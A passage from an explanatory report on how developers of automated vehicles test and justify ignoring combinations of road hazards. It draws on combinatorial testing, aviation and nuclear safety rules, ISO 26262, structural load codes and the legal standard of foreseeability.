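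The data also have gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough information to count the conditions. Complicated failures may be more common among the other 233 if they are harder to describe. The NASA figures come from 329 error reports on a scientific data system still in development. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions mattered. The researchers counted the doubtful conditions, so some of those failures may be simpler than they appear. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

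The software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, one of the systems reviewed in 2004, planned the probe's operations without human help, so it resembles an automated vehicle more closely than a database does. Tests of all pairs found more than 80 per cent of certain planning faults, but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interfaces.

Later studies covered more databases, servers and operating software. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, reports that none of the failures involved more than six factors. He also observes that software with more testing or more users has fewer single-factor failures, presumably because developers have already found the easy ones. Similarly, if a vehicle has passed separate tests in fog, on ice and around pedestrians, a larger share of its remaining failures would need a combination of factors, so developers should not expect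 single factors to cause two thirds of them.

### Trials on driving systems and cameras

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared covering arrays in simulated driving with random tests and with search-based testing, which uses earlier results to look for worse cases. The comparison used the same model of the surroundings for every method and matched the number of tests. At strength 3, the arrays found every type of fault in the study, while the other methods did not do so in every experiment. All the methods found some faults, though, and Klück and colleagues consider arrays and search complementary. A developer could use an array to find a suspicious combination, such as fog with a pedestrian, and then use search to find the speed at which the vehicle fails under those conditions.

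Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022), in a study listed on NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, planted faults in a driver assistance system. Choosing test scenarios by the interactions they covered significantly reduced the testing effort without making the tests less effective at finding those faults. However, planted faults may be simpler than those developers overlook.

Kuhn describes an experiment with satellite photographs that gives some evidence about learned perception. One model was trained to recognise aeroplanes in 21,151 images from Southern California, and another in 10,849 images from Northern California. Researchers divided each of 12 image features into three ranges, which gives 594 possible pairs of values. The model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images than on southern ones, but the model trained on the smaller northern set did no worse on southern images.

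Missing pairs may explain this. About 12 per cent of the pairs in the northern images never appeared in the southern ones, but only 2 per cent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. The model with more training images had therefore been trained on a smaller share of the pairs found in the other region. Two regions are too few to establish a rule, and Kuhn says much more work is needed to link missing combinations to errors.

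*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) describes a test-track dataset from Virginia that combines rain and darkness with a pedestrian. Its 1,231 images show a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m. Researchers took them in clear daylight, in rain by day, in rain at night, and in rain at night under streetlights. The rain fell at 64 mm an hour in all three rainy conditions. Such images can be used to measure how far away a system detects a person in each condition. But the dataset has no images from a clear night, so it covers only three of the four combinations of weather (clear or rainy) and light (day or night).

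This omission makes it impossible to measure the interaction. In an invented example, a camera detects the dummy at 200 m on a clear day, 150 m on a rainy day and 60 m on a rainy night. If it would detect the dummy at 110 m on a clear night, rain shortens the detection distance by 50 m both by day and at night, and there is no interaction. If it would detect the dummy at 190 m on a clear night, rain shortens the distance by 50 m by day but 130 m at night. The dataset's four conditions cannot distinguish these cases. A covering array of strength 2 would have included the clear night.

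### Measuring what existing tests cover

Many developers already have large collections of tests and can count the pairs of conditions in them. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2013) describe several measures for this purpose. In an example from Kuhn's 2024 talk, four tests of four two-valued factors contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs, or 79 per cent.

A similar count shows the weakness of testing hazards one at a time. Suppose a developer runs one test with no hazards and one test with each hazard alone. However many hazards there are, these tests cover exactly three quarters of all pairs. The missing quarter is every pair in which both hazards are present.

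*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a score for simulated driving tests that includes pairs, on the ground that driving failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. It describes each test by categories such as the ODD, the interaction between road users and the type of failure. The score is

coverage = α × (coverage of single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs),

where α lies between 0 and 1, and the first part is a weighted average over the categories. If one applied this formula to the hazard-by-hazard tests with α = 0.5, it would give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5 per cent. That sounds good for tests that never combine two hazards, so a safety case should list the missing pairs as well as the score.

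Other common measures count how many requirements a system meets or how many prepared scenarios it can handle. Applied Intuition's *Using Domain Coverage to Measure an Automated Driving System's Performance* (2020) warns that both can create a false sense of security, because they depend on developers testing the right things. The company, which sells testing software, proposes measuring coverage across the ODD instead, so that developers can create tests for the gaps. Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026), in *Scenario Coverage*, show a scene that the self-driving company Nuro generated from a verbal description to fill such a gap.

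However, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can define simple and relevant coverage criteria, like those engineers use for software, for automated vehicles. Counting pairs is simple, but its relevance depends on whether the list contains the right factors and the interaction rule holds for vehicles.

### Does the interaction rule apply to automated vehicles?

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the rule may hold because ordinary programs contain few complex decisions. In five airborne systems, 74 per cent of 7,685 branching statements depended on one variable, and 98 per cent on at most three. A neural network has no such statements for driving conditions, and its output may depend on thousands of pixels at once. This explanation might apply to the programmed response that made the Cruise robotaxi pull over, but not to a learned detector that misses a person.

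NIST accepts that the usual measures of code coverage don't suit neural networks, and argues that input coverage may therefore be the only way to judge whether the tests are adequate. That is a good reason to measure input coverage, but not evidence that six factors are enough. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues make a more modest claim in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, that combinatorial methods "can add confidence".

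Physical hazards can also be exceptions to the rule. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car on a dry road in clear air had 404 m to spare. Suppose several mild conditions each use up 90 m of this. Four together leave 44 m, but a fifth causes a collision, so the failure needs five factors. An array that covers every triple might not include a test with all five. Testers could still predict the collision from the recorded distances to spare, as with fog on ice.

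NIST recommends testing combinations of five to seven factors for autonomous systems. It counts four in the 2016 Florida crash: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The count depends on how the factors are defined. A tester who lists "contrast with the background" as one factor would combine the truck's colour and the sky, leaving three. If a system has 20 factors with four possible values each, covering every combination of values for any seven factors takes at least 16,384 tests. At one minute each, these would take 11 days on a single simulator, so a company with many computers could run several times that number. That many tests are not feasible on a test track, although the few dozen needed to cover every pair might be.

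#### Dividing continuous quantities into values

Visibility, grip and speed are continuous, so testers must divide each into ranges and test one value per range. They then assume that a vehicle that copes with that value copes with the whole range. For braking, this assumption is safer if they test the worst value in each range, such as the thickest fog and the least grip. A vehicle that stops in time in those conditions will also stop in time in thinner fog and with better grip.

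Learned perception may not behave so regularly. A detector might find a person in thick fog but miss the same person in thinner fog, because the background has become visible and resembles the person. Applied Intuition describes failures of automated driving as "inherently non-continuous", which makes it risky to infer the result for one value from the result for another. Finer ranges help, but they quickly increase the number of tests. One reason to combine arrays with search is that search can examine a suspicious region more closely without using finer ranges for every factor.

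#### What simulators may get wrong

A covering array lists combinations of conditions to test, but the simulator may not reproduce them all. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, cannot place a pedestrian where another road user is already standing. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), a test may therefore contain fewer pedestrians than the tester specified, and CARLA does not record how many it placed. A test meant to combine fog with a crowd could be counted as covering that combination even if the simulator placed too few pedestrians to form a crowd.

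Glare is also difficult to simulate. CARLA lets testers set the sun's position, but *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) points out that reliable results also require a correct model of the system under test, especially when the sun shines at an oblique angle. If the camera model leaves out how light scatters in the lens, developers can learn little about a crash like the one at Rimrock from a test with low sun and a pedestrian. They can check a few combinations on a track, but they would have to choose them carefully.

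The same test can give different results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that CARLA could produce different sensor data for the same situation, so the researchers ran each test five times. If a vehicle fails in a particular combination one time in five, a single test would miss the failure 80 per cent of the time, and five independent runs would still miss it 33 per cent of the time. A covering array guarantees that a combination appears, but the test may need to be repeated to reveal a failure.

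#### Road users who move and react

Kuhn and colleagues warned in a 2004 paper that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as driving software does. When Garcia Guerra and Teng published *Guidelines for evaluation of complex multi agent test scenarios* in 2023, Singapore's test framework for vehicles without a safety driver mostly used scenarios with one other road user or none. Its method for finding edge cases was to set the parameters to extreme values. Garcia Guerra and Teng object that many serious accidents involve several road users and a sequence of events, as the Cruise crash did.

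NIST's sequence covering arrays are sets of tests that together include every possible order of any t events. Two tests are always enough for pairs, because running all the events in one order and then in reverse puts each event both before and after every other. But a car might pass before a person steps onto the road in one test and after the person has left in the other, so neither test would have both there at once. Testers would have to vary the timing as well as the order.

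*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that combinatorial testing can help cover road layouts, but that traffic can develop in too many ways to explore them all. Most researchers therefore concentrate on critical scenarios. This requires fewer tests, but someone has to judge in advance which scenarios are critical.

#### Rare and common combinations count the same

Coverage also ignores how often a combination occurs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that the method relies on set theory, whereas machine learning traditionally relies on probability. A pair that occurs every morning and one that occurs once in a century count equally. Passing 199 of 200 tests therefore does not show that a vehicle drives safely 99.5 per cent of the time, because the failed test might represent a common combination.

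Defenders of the method see this equal treatment as an advantage when looking for failures. NIST points out that ordinary tests would probably omit many rare combinations, while a covering array includes them by design. Testers can also account for frequency afterwards. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that first covers the combinations of ranges and then picks exact values within them, often according to how common those values are on real roads.

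Hussein Mehanna, then head of robotics at Cruise, wanted frequency to play a larger part in choosing what to test. According to Applied Intuition's *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road AVs*, he told a NIST workshop that full coverage was impractical, and the panel advised setting priorities by how frequent and severe a scenario is. This is sensible for a developer with limited time, but if the developer estimates frequency by treating hazards as independent, tests that combine ice with people on the road may be among the first it drops.

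## Engineering rules for ignoring a coincidence

A developer might skip testing a vehicle on ice with people on the road because the two seem unlikely to occur together. Other industries have written rules for this kind of choice. Aircraft designers may leave out some combinations of failures, and nuclear engineers may leave out some combinations of natural disasters. Structural engineers do not assume that a roof will bear the heaviest snow and the strongest wind at once. Each rule relies on facts about aircraft, power plants or buildings that may not be true of a public road.

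### How often independent hazards coincide

Suppose that fog occurs λ1 times a year on a stretch of road and lasts d1 on average, while cars stall there λ2 times a year and stay for d2. Fog is then present for a share λ1d1 of the time. If cars stall independently of fog, the same share of stalls begins in fog, which gives λ1λ2d1 coincidences a year. Fog can also arrive when a stalled car is already there, and this adds λ1λ2d2. When both events are rare, the coincidence rate is therefore about

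λ1λ2(d1 + d2).

Suppose fog comes 10 times a year for 5 hours, and a car stalls 4 times a year for half an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate is

10 × 4 × (5 + 0.5)/8,760 ≈ 0.025 a year,

or once in 40 years. An operator whose vehicles use 1,000 such stretches should expect 25 coincidences a year. Each lasts d1d2/(d1 + d2) on average, or about 27 minutes. On a road as busy as the toll lanes at Fort Worth, some 380 vehicles would arrive in that time. In ten out of eleven cases the fog is there first, so vehicles could already have slowed down for it when the car stalls.

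The formula fails if the hazards are dependent. If cars stall ten times as often in fog as on average, the rate rises from 0.025 to about 0.23 a year. Hazards also coincide more often if they share a season. If fog and stalls both happened only in one quarter of the year, at four times their average rates, they would coincide four times as often.

An analyst can also enter the wrong duration. At Fort Worth the freezing rain lasted 36 minutes, but the relevant duration is that of the ice, which was still there almost four hours after the rain stopped.

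Another mistake is to treat the 1,000 stretches as one long road with 10,000 fogs and 4,000 stalls a year. The formula then gives about 25,000 coincidences instead of 25, because it counts fog on one stretch and a stalled car on another as a coincidence. The formula also assumes that events of the same kind rarely overlap, which is false for a whole road network.

The average of 25 a year is correct even if one bank of fog covers a hundred stretches at once. But most of the 25 may then fall on a few mornings, when the operator's staff are busiest.

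### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration approves American airliners. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for manufacturers to meet its rules on failures. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must not result from a single failure, and it must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. In calculations, this is a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour.

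The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. This gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. The regulators could not practically analyse every hazard to check that total, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

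The limit for each condition thus depends on how many conditions there are. If an automated vehicle had 100,000 dangerous combinations of conditions, each could occur only once in a trillion hours for the same total.

It also matters how long a fleet is in service, as these invented fleets show:

| Fleet | Hours over its whole life | Expected occurrences at 1 in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 airliners, 60,000 hours each | 300 million | 0.3 |
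| 1 million cars, 10,000 hours each | 10 billion | 10 |
| 10 million cars, 10,000 hours each | 100 billion | 100 |

A manufacturer that builds a million cars should expect such an event ten times, so it could not call the event extremely improbable in the FAA's sense. A car crash usually kills fewer people than an airliner crash, which is a reason to accept a higher rate. But the manufacturer would then be arguing that the event is tolerable, not that it will not happen.

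The FAA does not accept a low calculated probability as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. By this standard, after the Fort Worth pileup, no calculation could justify leaving people on an icy highway out of a safety analysis.

#### Single and hidden failures

Aircraft manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Manufacturers must therefore show independence before they multiply probabilities. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which this guidance replaced, similarly required designers to assume further failures on the same flight unless they could show that the joint probability with the first failure was extremely low.

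Three kinds of analysis are used to test for independence. Zonal analysis covers equipment installed close together, where a fault in one system could damage its neighbour. Particular risk analysis covers outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. Common mode analysis covers shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. The FAA's examples of common causes include the failure of sensors that supply several systems. The camera and radar that the Philadelphia Ford's safeguards shared would be such sensors.

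A hidden failure is one that nobody detects when it happens, such as a backup pump breaking while the main pump is working. The coincidence formula explains why these failures get special treatment. If the crew learns of the broken pump within an hour, the main pump has only that hour to fail too. If nobody finds the fault until an inspection 1,000 hours later, the main pump has about 1,000 times as long to fail.

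Aircraft manufacturers must eliminate hidden failures that could contribute to a catastrophe where this is practical. Otherwise, they can limit the time between checks so that the failure rate multiplied by that time is at most 1 in 1,000. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure occurs 4 times in a million hours and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so the product is 4 in 1,000. Together with a second, much rarer failure, it would cause a catastrophe on only 1 in a billion flights, but the design still breaks the rule because the hidden failure alone is too likely. The rule is a sensible precaution, since the manufacturer may have underestimated the rate of the second failure.

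A road vehicle can have hidden failures too, such as a radar knocked slightly out of line in a car park. The Tesla investigation concerns a similar problem, in which a system did not detect in time that its cameras' visibility had degraded.

#### Assigned probabilities for weather

If an aircraft is designed for a certain kind of weather, manufacturers should usually assume that it will meet that weather, with a probability of 1. The FAA also accepts some standard values without further justification:

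| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Icing of the ordinary kinds covered by the design rules | 1 |
| Icing from unusually large supercooled drops | 1 in 100 per flight hour |
| Headwind above 25 knots at take-off or landing | 1 in 100 flights (1 in 200 in newer data) |
| Gusts and turbulence at the design limit | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Icing worse than the aircraft is certified for | no accepted value |

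If a probability has no accepted value, a manufacturer must justify its own value or use 1. Before multiplying the probability of bad weather by the probability of a failure, it must also check that the two are independent or account for their dependence.

These rules would be strict for an automated vehicle. An operator that includes both fog and ice in its operational design domain would have to assume that they occur together, unless it had good data showing that they rarely do.

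The FAA also limits how manufacturers average risk. If a failure is dangerous only during landing, its probability must be low enough during landing, and the manufacturer may not average it over the whole flight. Under a similar rule, a fleet operator would have to meet its safety target on icy miles alone, without averaging in the much larger number of dry miles.

#### What aircraft engineers can do that road engineers cannot

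Aircraft engineers can make failures independent by routing hydraulic lines through different parts of the fuselage or buying two computers from different suppliers. Operators of automated vehicles can do the same with sensors and brakes, but they can't separate ice from the crashes it causes.

The FAA's probabilities also apply mainly to parts that break at a known rate. Design errors have no such rate, and manufacturers cannot test every state of a complex system, so they control these errors through a disciplined development process, which must include checking that the requirements are complete and correct. Neither method fits a learned detector well. When the detector misses a person in glare, no part has broken, and nobody can write a complete description of what a person looks like.

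Some aviation safety rules don't use probabilities because the circumstances vary too much. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for the failure of evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Another rule ensures that a single brake failure at most doubles the stopping distance, so there is no need to analyse when and where the failure might happen. A comparable rule for roads could, for example, require an automated vehicle always to be able to stop within the current range of its sensors, given the grip it has measured. Such a rule would cover fog on an icy road without anyone having to estimate how often the two coincide.

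### Road vehicles: exposure classes and triple faults

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, uses frequency to decide how much effort a hazard deserves. Engineers put each driving situation into an exposure class. Together with severity and controllability, the class determines how strictly they must develop the system, from level A to the strictest, D. For faults that could kill and that people could hardly control, the levels are:

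| Exposure class | Share of driving time | Level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | very small | A |
| E2 | less than 1% | B |
| E3 | 1 to 10% | C |
| E4 | more than 10% | D |

Another class, E0, covers situations so unusual as to be incredible, such as an aeroplane landing on the highway. Engineers may leave these out if they record why.

An engineer could misuse the exposure classes by dividing a situation into many rare ones. Suppose a brake fault is dangerous on wet roads, which make up 5 per cent of driving. This puts the situation in class E3 and gives level C. If the engineer instead lists separate situations, such as wet roads at night, wet roads in fog and wet roads with a stopped car, each may be rare enough for level A or B, although the fault is as dangerous as before. ISO 26262 does not allow a list so detailed that it lowers the level inappropriately. Dismissing "fog, ice and a person between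 two stopped cars" as too specific in a safety case is the same error.

Engineers must also ignore the number of vehicles when they estimate exposure. This makes sense if the aim is to limit the risk to each driver, because selling a second car does not make the first one more dangerous. But a combination with a low exposure class may still occur often across a large fleet.

For combinations of broken parts, ISO 26262 has a simple default. Engineers may treat a fault as safe if it can do harm only together with two or more other independent faults, unless the safety concept shows that the combination matters. The default is easy to defend for electronics. Suppose each of three parts fails once in a million hours and the vehicle detects each failure within 10 hours. By the coincidence formula, two particular parts are broken together once in 50 billion hours. For three independent events the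 formula becomes

λ1λ2λ3(d1d2 + d1d3 + d2d3),

which gives once in about 3 million billion hours. Requiring a third fault makes the coincidence almost 70,000 times rarer.

Adding a weather condition makes a combination rarer by a much smaller factor than that. The fog in the earlier example occurs for 50 hours a year, or 1 hour in 175. Even if fog were independent of everything else, adding it to a combination would make the combination only about 175 times rarer. The factor is much smaller for adding ice to a combination that already includes a crash. A rule that three simultaneous faults can be ignored therefore doesn't justify ignoring three simultaneous road hazards.

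Langner, a company that sells industrial security software, objects to such cut-offs in general. Its blog post about nuclear and chemical plants complains that analysts often stop after showing that no single failure is unacceptable, and that they exclude combinations merely because nobody has seen them. It adds that an attacker would deliberately make several components fail together. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about attackers is sound and applies to any fleet that receives its software over the air. ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for dependent failures but leaves deliberate attacks to other standards.

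#### Dependent triggering conditions

Under ISO 21448, the standard for unsafe behaviour that occurs without a component failing, a triggering condition can be a combination of circumstances. A detector may miss a person because of fog and an unusual coat, though neither alone would have caused the miss. The engineer needs the probability of the fog and the coat occurring together. Multiplying their separate probabilities is correct only if people are as likely to wear such a coat in fog as at other times, but road workers and stranded drivers often put on reflective jackets when visibility is poor.

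An annex of the standard gives the rate of harm as the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by three conditional probabilities. These are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, that nobody can then prevent the harm, and that the harm is severe. In the Rimrock crash, the hazardous behaviour was driving on while the cameras were dazzled. The first conditional probability is therefore the chance that people are on the road when the sun is dazzling the cameras. An engineer who used the chance for an average mile would be implicitly assuming that the presence of people on the road is independent of dazzle.

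A learned detector's misses also depend on one another over time. The fog, the person's coat and the background hardly change within a second, so a detector that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next. Suppose it examines ten images a second and misses the person in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person for a whole second would be one in 10 billion. Counting images as independent safeguards can therefore make a detector look far safer than it is.

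### Nuclear plants: consequential, correlated and independent hazards

Nuclear engineers sort combinations of external hazards by how they arise. In a consequential combination, one hazard causes the other, as when an earthquake causes a tsunami. In a correlated combination, the hazards share a cause, as when one storm brings high wind, heavy rain and a storm surge. Independent hazards, such as an earthquake and heavy snow, coincide only by chance.

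The coincidence formula applies only to independent combinations, which an engineer can leave out by showing that their joint frequency is very low. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements treat a consequence, such as a flood caused by an earthquake, as part of the original event, so an engineer who includes the earthquake must also include the flood. For correlated hazards, the engineer has to estimate how often the shared cause produces both.

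The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 began with a consequential combination, an earthquake that caused a tsunami. The magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the three operating reactors shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami, about 14 metres high, flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. It was air-cooled and stood on higher ground. It served units 5 and 6, which survived, but the cores of units 1 to 3 melted.

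If each generator independently failed on 1 occasion in 100, twelve particular generators would all fail on 1 occasion in a million billion billion. This figure did not apply because a single wave could reach nearly all the generators or their switchgear.

However, the plant's owner knew that earthquakes cause tsunamis and had assessed the plant for a wave of about 6 metres. It underestimated how large the tsunami could be. A developer of automated vehicles could make the same mistake by testing the combination of fog and a pedestrian only in thin fog and with one person walking upright.

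Sorting combinations of road hazards into the three categories shows a developer which ones the formula cannot exclude. People on the carriageway after a crash on ice are a consequence of the crash, so a safety case that includes the crash should also include them. Fog and ice are correlated because cold, still weather favours both. A burst radiator hose and fog are nearly independent.

The frequencies are harder to transfer to roads. A nuclear plant stays in one place, so its engineers can study centuries of floods and earthquakes there. European regulators expect a plant's design to withstand natural hazards that are likely to occur there no more than once in 10,000 years. An automated vehicle meets different hazards on every road, and few roads have a weather station, let alone a long record of people on the carriageway. An operator with one fixed route could come closest to nuclear practice,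 because its staff could examine each bridge, crest and narrow shoulder.

### Structures: one extreme load and ordinary values of the others

Structural engineers usually assume that two loads will coincide, but not that both will be extreme. Under the European standard EN 1990, they take one variable load, called the leading load, at its full value and multiply the others by a combination factor below 1. For weather, the full value has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. The recommended factor is 0.6 for wind and 0.5 for snow in most low-lying places. The engineers then repeat the calculation with another load leading and design for the worse result.

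Suppose that the full snow load on a roof is 1.0 kilonewton per square metre and that wind can press down with 0.8. EN 1990 multiplies variable loads by a safety factor of 1.5, so the two cases are

snow leading: 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.22

wind leading: 1.5 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.95.

The roof must carry a combined load of 2.22, plus its own weight. Designing for the two combined loads at full value would require 2.70, and considering each alone would require only 1.50.

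Ignoring the coincidence of extreme snow and extreme wind is defensible because both are brief compared with the life of a building, so their peaks seldom coincide. Where the two are dependent, engineers account for the dependence separately. For instance, wind can blow snow into deep drifts, so the standards have special load patterns for drifts. The rule is also easier to defend because the loads add up in a known way and the safety factors leave a reserve.

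A similar rule would have exposed the problem in the earlier stopping-distance example, where a car at 30 m/s passed separate tests in fog and on ice. Suppose that a tester combines the 100 m visibility of thick fog with ordinary winter grip, a friction coefficient of 0.4. The car needs

30 + 30²/(2 × 0.4 × 9.81) ≈ 145 m

to stop, so it fails. To pass, it would have to slow to about 24 m/s (88 km/h). That is still much too fast for fog on ice, where the limit was 13 m/s, but the test reveals that the developer needs to look at visibility and grip together.

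The rule works less well for people on the road. Snow has an ordinary winter value, but the ordinary number of people on a motorway carriageway is zero, so a tester who combined thick fog with ordinary values of everything else would leave them out. The tester would have to include at least one person deliberately, just as engineers assume that somebody will stand on a balcony.

Learned perception also makes the structural rule harder to apply. A roof that carries a load of 2.22 also carries any smaller load of the same pattern, but learned detectors can fail irregularly, so a test with one extreme and several ordinary values is weak evidence about the values in between. The rule is therefore best suited to braking, grip and distance.

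### What counts as "reasonably foreseeable"

Rules for automated driving use a verbal standard instead of a number like the FAA's. UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires that an active system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The European Union's regulation on automated driving requires a system to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios in its operational design domain. When the European regulation was still a draft, Cieslik and colleagues noted that foreseeable, preventable and tolerable accidents had no exact interpretation.

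The word "preventable" is the more precise of the two. Regulation No 157 includes a model of a competent and careful driver, which Japan proposed, and counts a collision as preventable if this driver would have avoided it. The model driver brakes at up to 0.774 g, which a car can manage on a good dry road. On ice the limit is only about 0.1 g, so the model would need to be adapted for those conditions.

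The starting point of the comparison also matters. Suppose a stopped car appears out of the fog 100 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s on ice. Nobody could prevent the collision from that moment, but a careful driver would have slowed to 13 m/s before seeing the car and could have stopped. A manufacturer that starts every comparison when the obstacle appears could classify the worst combinations of hazards as unpreventable, even though its vehicle made the collision unavoidable by driving too fast.

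"Foreseeable" has no comparable model, though researchers have proposed numerical methods. Courts have long applied the word in negligence cases, which decide whether someone took reasonable care. Three British decisions are helpful, although they do not bind the authorities that approve vehicles.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the street outside a ground in Manchester. Players had hit balls into the street about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the accident was foreseeable but that a reasonable person could disregard such a small risk. A company with 1,000 such grounds would have sent about 200 balls a year into the street, which would have made this defence harder to use. A fleet operator would have the same difficulty with the stalled car in fog, which it might meet 25 times a year on a stretch where a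 single driver might meet it once in a lifetime.

*The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967) limited this defence. The court held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk if it is easy to eliminate. Slowing down in fog is easy, so the rarity of fog and ice occurring together would be a poor excuse for keeping up speed.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) addressed how precisely an accident must be foreseeable. A boy in Edinburgh was burned when a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and caused an explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords considered it enough that burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable. By this reasoning, Cruise could not have defended itself by arguing that the exact sequence of events in San Francisco was odd, because a car that drives on after hitting someone could foreseeably injure them further.

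#### The UN regulation of 2026

The rules that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 consist of two texts. One is to become UN Regulation No 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation, this regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and small four-wheeled vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which is also intended for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

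Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that the draft global regulation relied on a safety case rather than a single performance figure that every system must reach. Since the test is the absence of unreasonable risk, a manufacturer must argue that ignoring a coincidence is reasonable, and the authority must judge the argument. This is more flexible than the FAA's 1-in-a-billion figure and suits a technology whose failure rates nobody knows well, but two authorities can reach different conclusions about the same coincidence.

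According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, draft guidance on the rules adds no obligations of its own and deals with how a system performs in nominal, critical and failure situations. A working party was due to discuss a later version in mid-September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A combination of hazards can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, a person stepping out in fog is a critical situation, and a radar covered in ice may be a failure. A manufacturer that tests critical situations with working sensors, and sensor failures on an empty road, will have covered both categories without testing the two together.

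The global regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval and report on their safety, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes. These reports could gradually change what counts as foreseeable, because a manufacturer can hardly call a combination unforeseeable if another fleet's reports already include it. The NTSB's investigations have already made some combinations foreseeable, such as people on an icy highway or a driver standing beside a stopped car at night.

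## Estimating the risk of a combination from models and miles

A manufacturer that wants to leave a combination of hazards out of its safety case needs to estimate the risk, which is the frequency of the combination multiplied by the probability that the vehicle crashes when it encounters that combination. Engineers can estimate these two numbers separately and combine them in a model, or they can let a fleet drive and count the crashes. A model can cover combinations that no vehicle has encountered yet, but engineers have to decide which of its numbers depend on one another. Road driving avoids that decision but requires an enormous number of miles.

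### A crash as a hazard and a failure together

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and Intel start from the idea that an automated vehicle crashes when a road hazard coincides with a vehicle failure. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a car on a highway at 100 to 130 km/h.

The car is always in one of a few states, beginning with normal driving. When a hazard appears, the car either detects it or overlooks it. The car may detect an overlooked hazard late, or the hazard may go away or cause a crash. The car can also crash after detecting a hazard late, or after detecting it in time but responding badly. The car stays in each state for a random time and then moves to another with fixed probabilities, until it crashes or the period ends.

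The researchers measured the frequency of hazards in drone recordings of German highways. They counted a hazard whenever a car could have hit the one in front within 5 seconds, under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. Each hazard lasts about 4 seconds, and the next begins about 18 seconds later. These are everyday events between cars and involve no pedestrians.

A simple calculation nearly reproduces the model's results. At one hazard every 22 seconds, a car meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. If it crashes in one in a million of the hazards it detects in time, the expected number of crashes is 1.5, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 per cent. The model gives slightly more than 80 per cent.

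Suppose that the car never crashes after a timely detection, but fails to detect 1 hazard in 10,000 in time and crashes in 1 in 10,000 of those cases. It then crashes once in 100 million hazards, so the probability of a crash over the same period is only about 1.5 per cent, compared with almost 2 per cent from the model. The result is reassuring mainly because it assumes that the car nearly always avoids a crash after a late detection. This may be true when the car ahead brakes gently, but hardly when a person is standing on an icy highway in fog.

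### Combined failures in the 2025 model

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several driving conditions. A car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast (above 15 m/s) or slow, and braking or not, which gives eight states. Braking at 2 m/s² or more stands for a hazard, and crashes can happen only in the four braking states. A crash counts as serious in a fast state and minor in a slow one.

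The researchers used recordings of human drivers at up to 80 km/h to estimate how often cars move between these states. They had no such data for most failures of the automated system, so they tried a range of values. Overlooking hazards did the most harm in fast driving between intersections, so they would improve perception there first.

One study combined failures of perception with failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to a hazard. It consisted of ten experiments with these values:

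| Quantity | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Probability of overlooking a hazard at first | 10^−6 to 10^−4 |
| Failure rate of the policy after timely detection | 10^−6 or 10^−5 |
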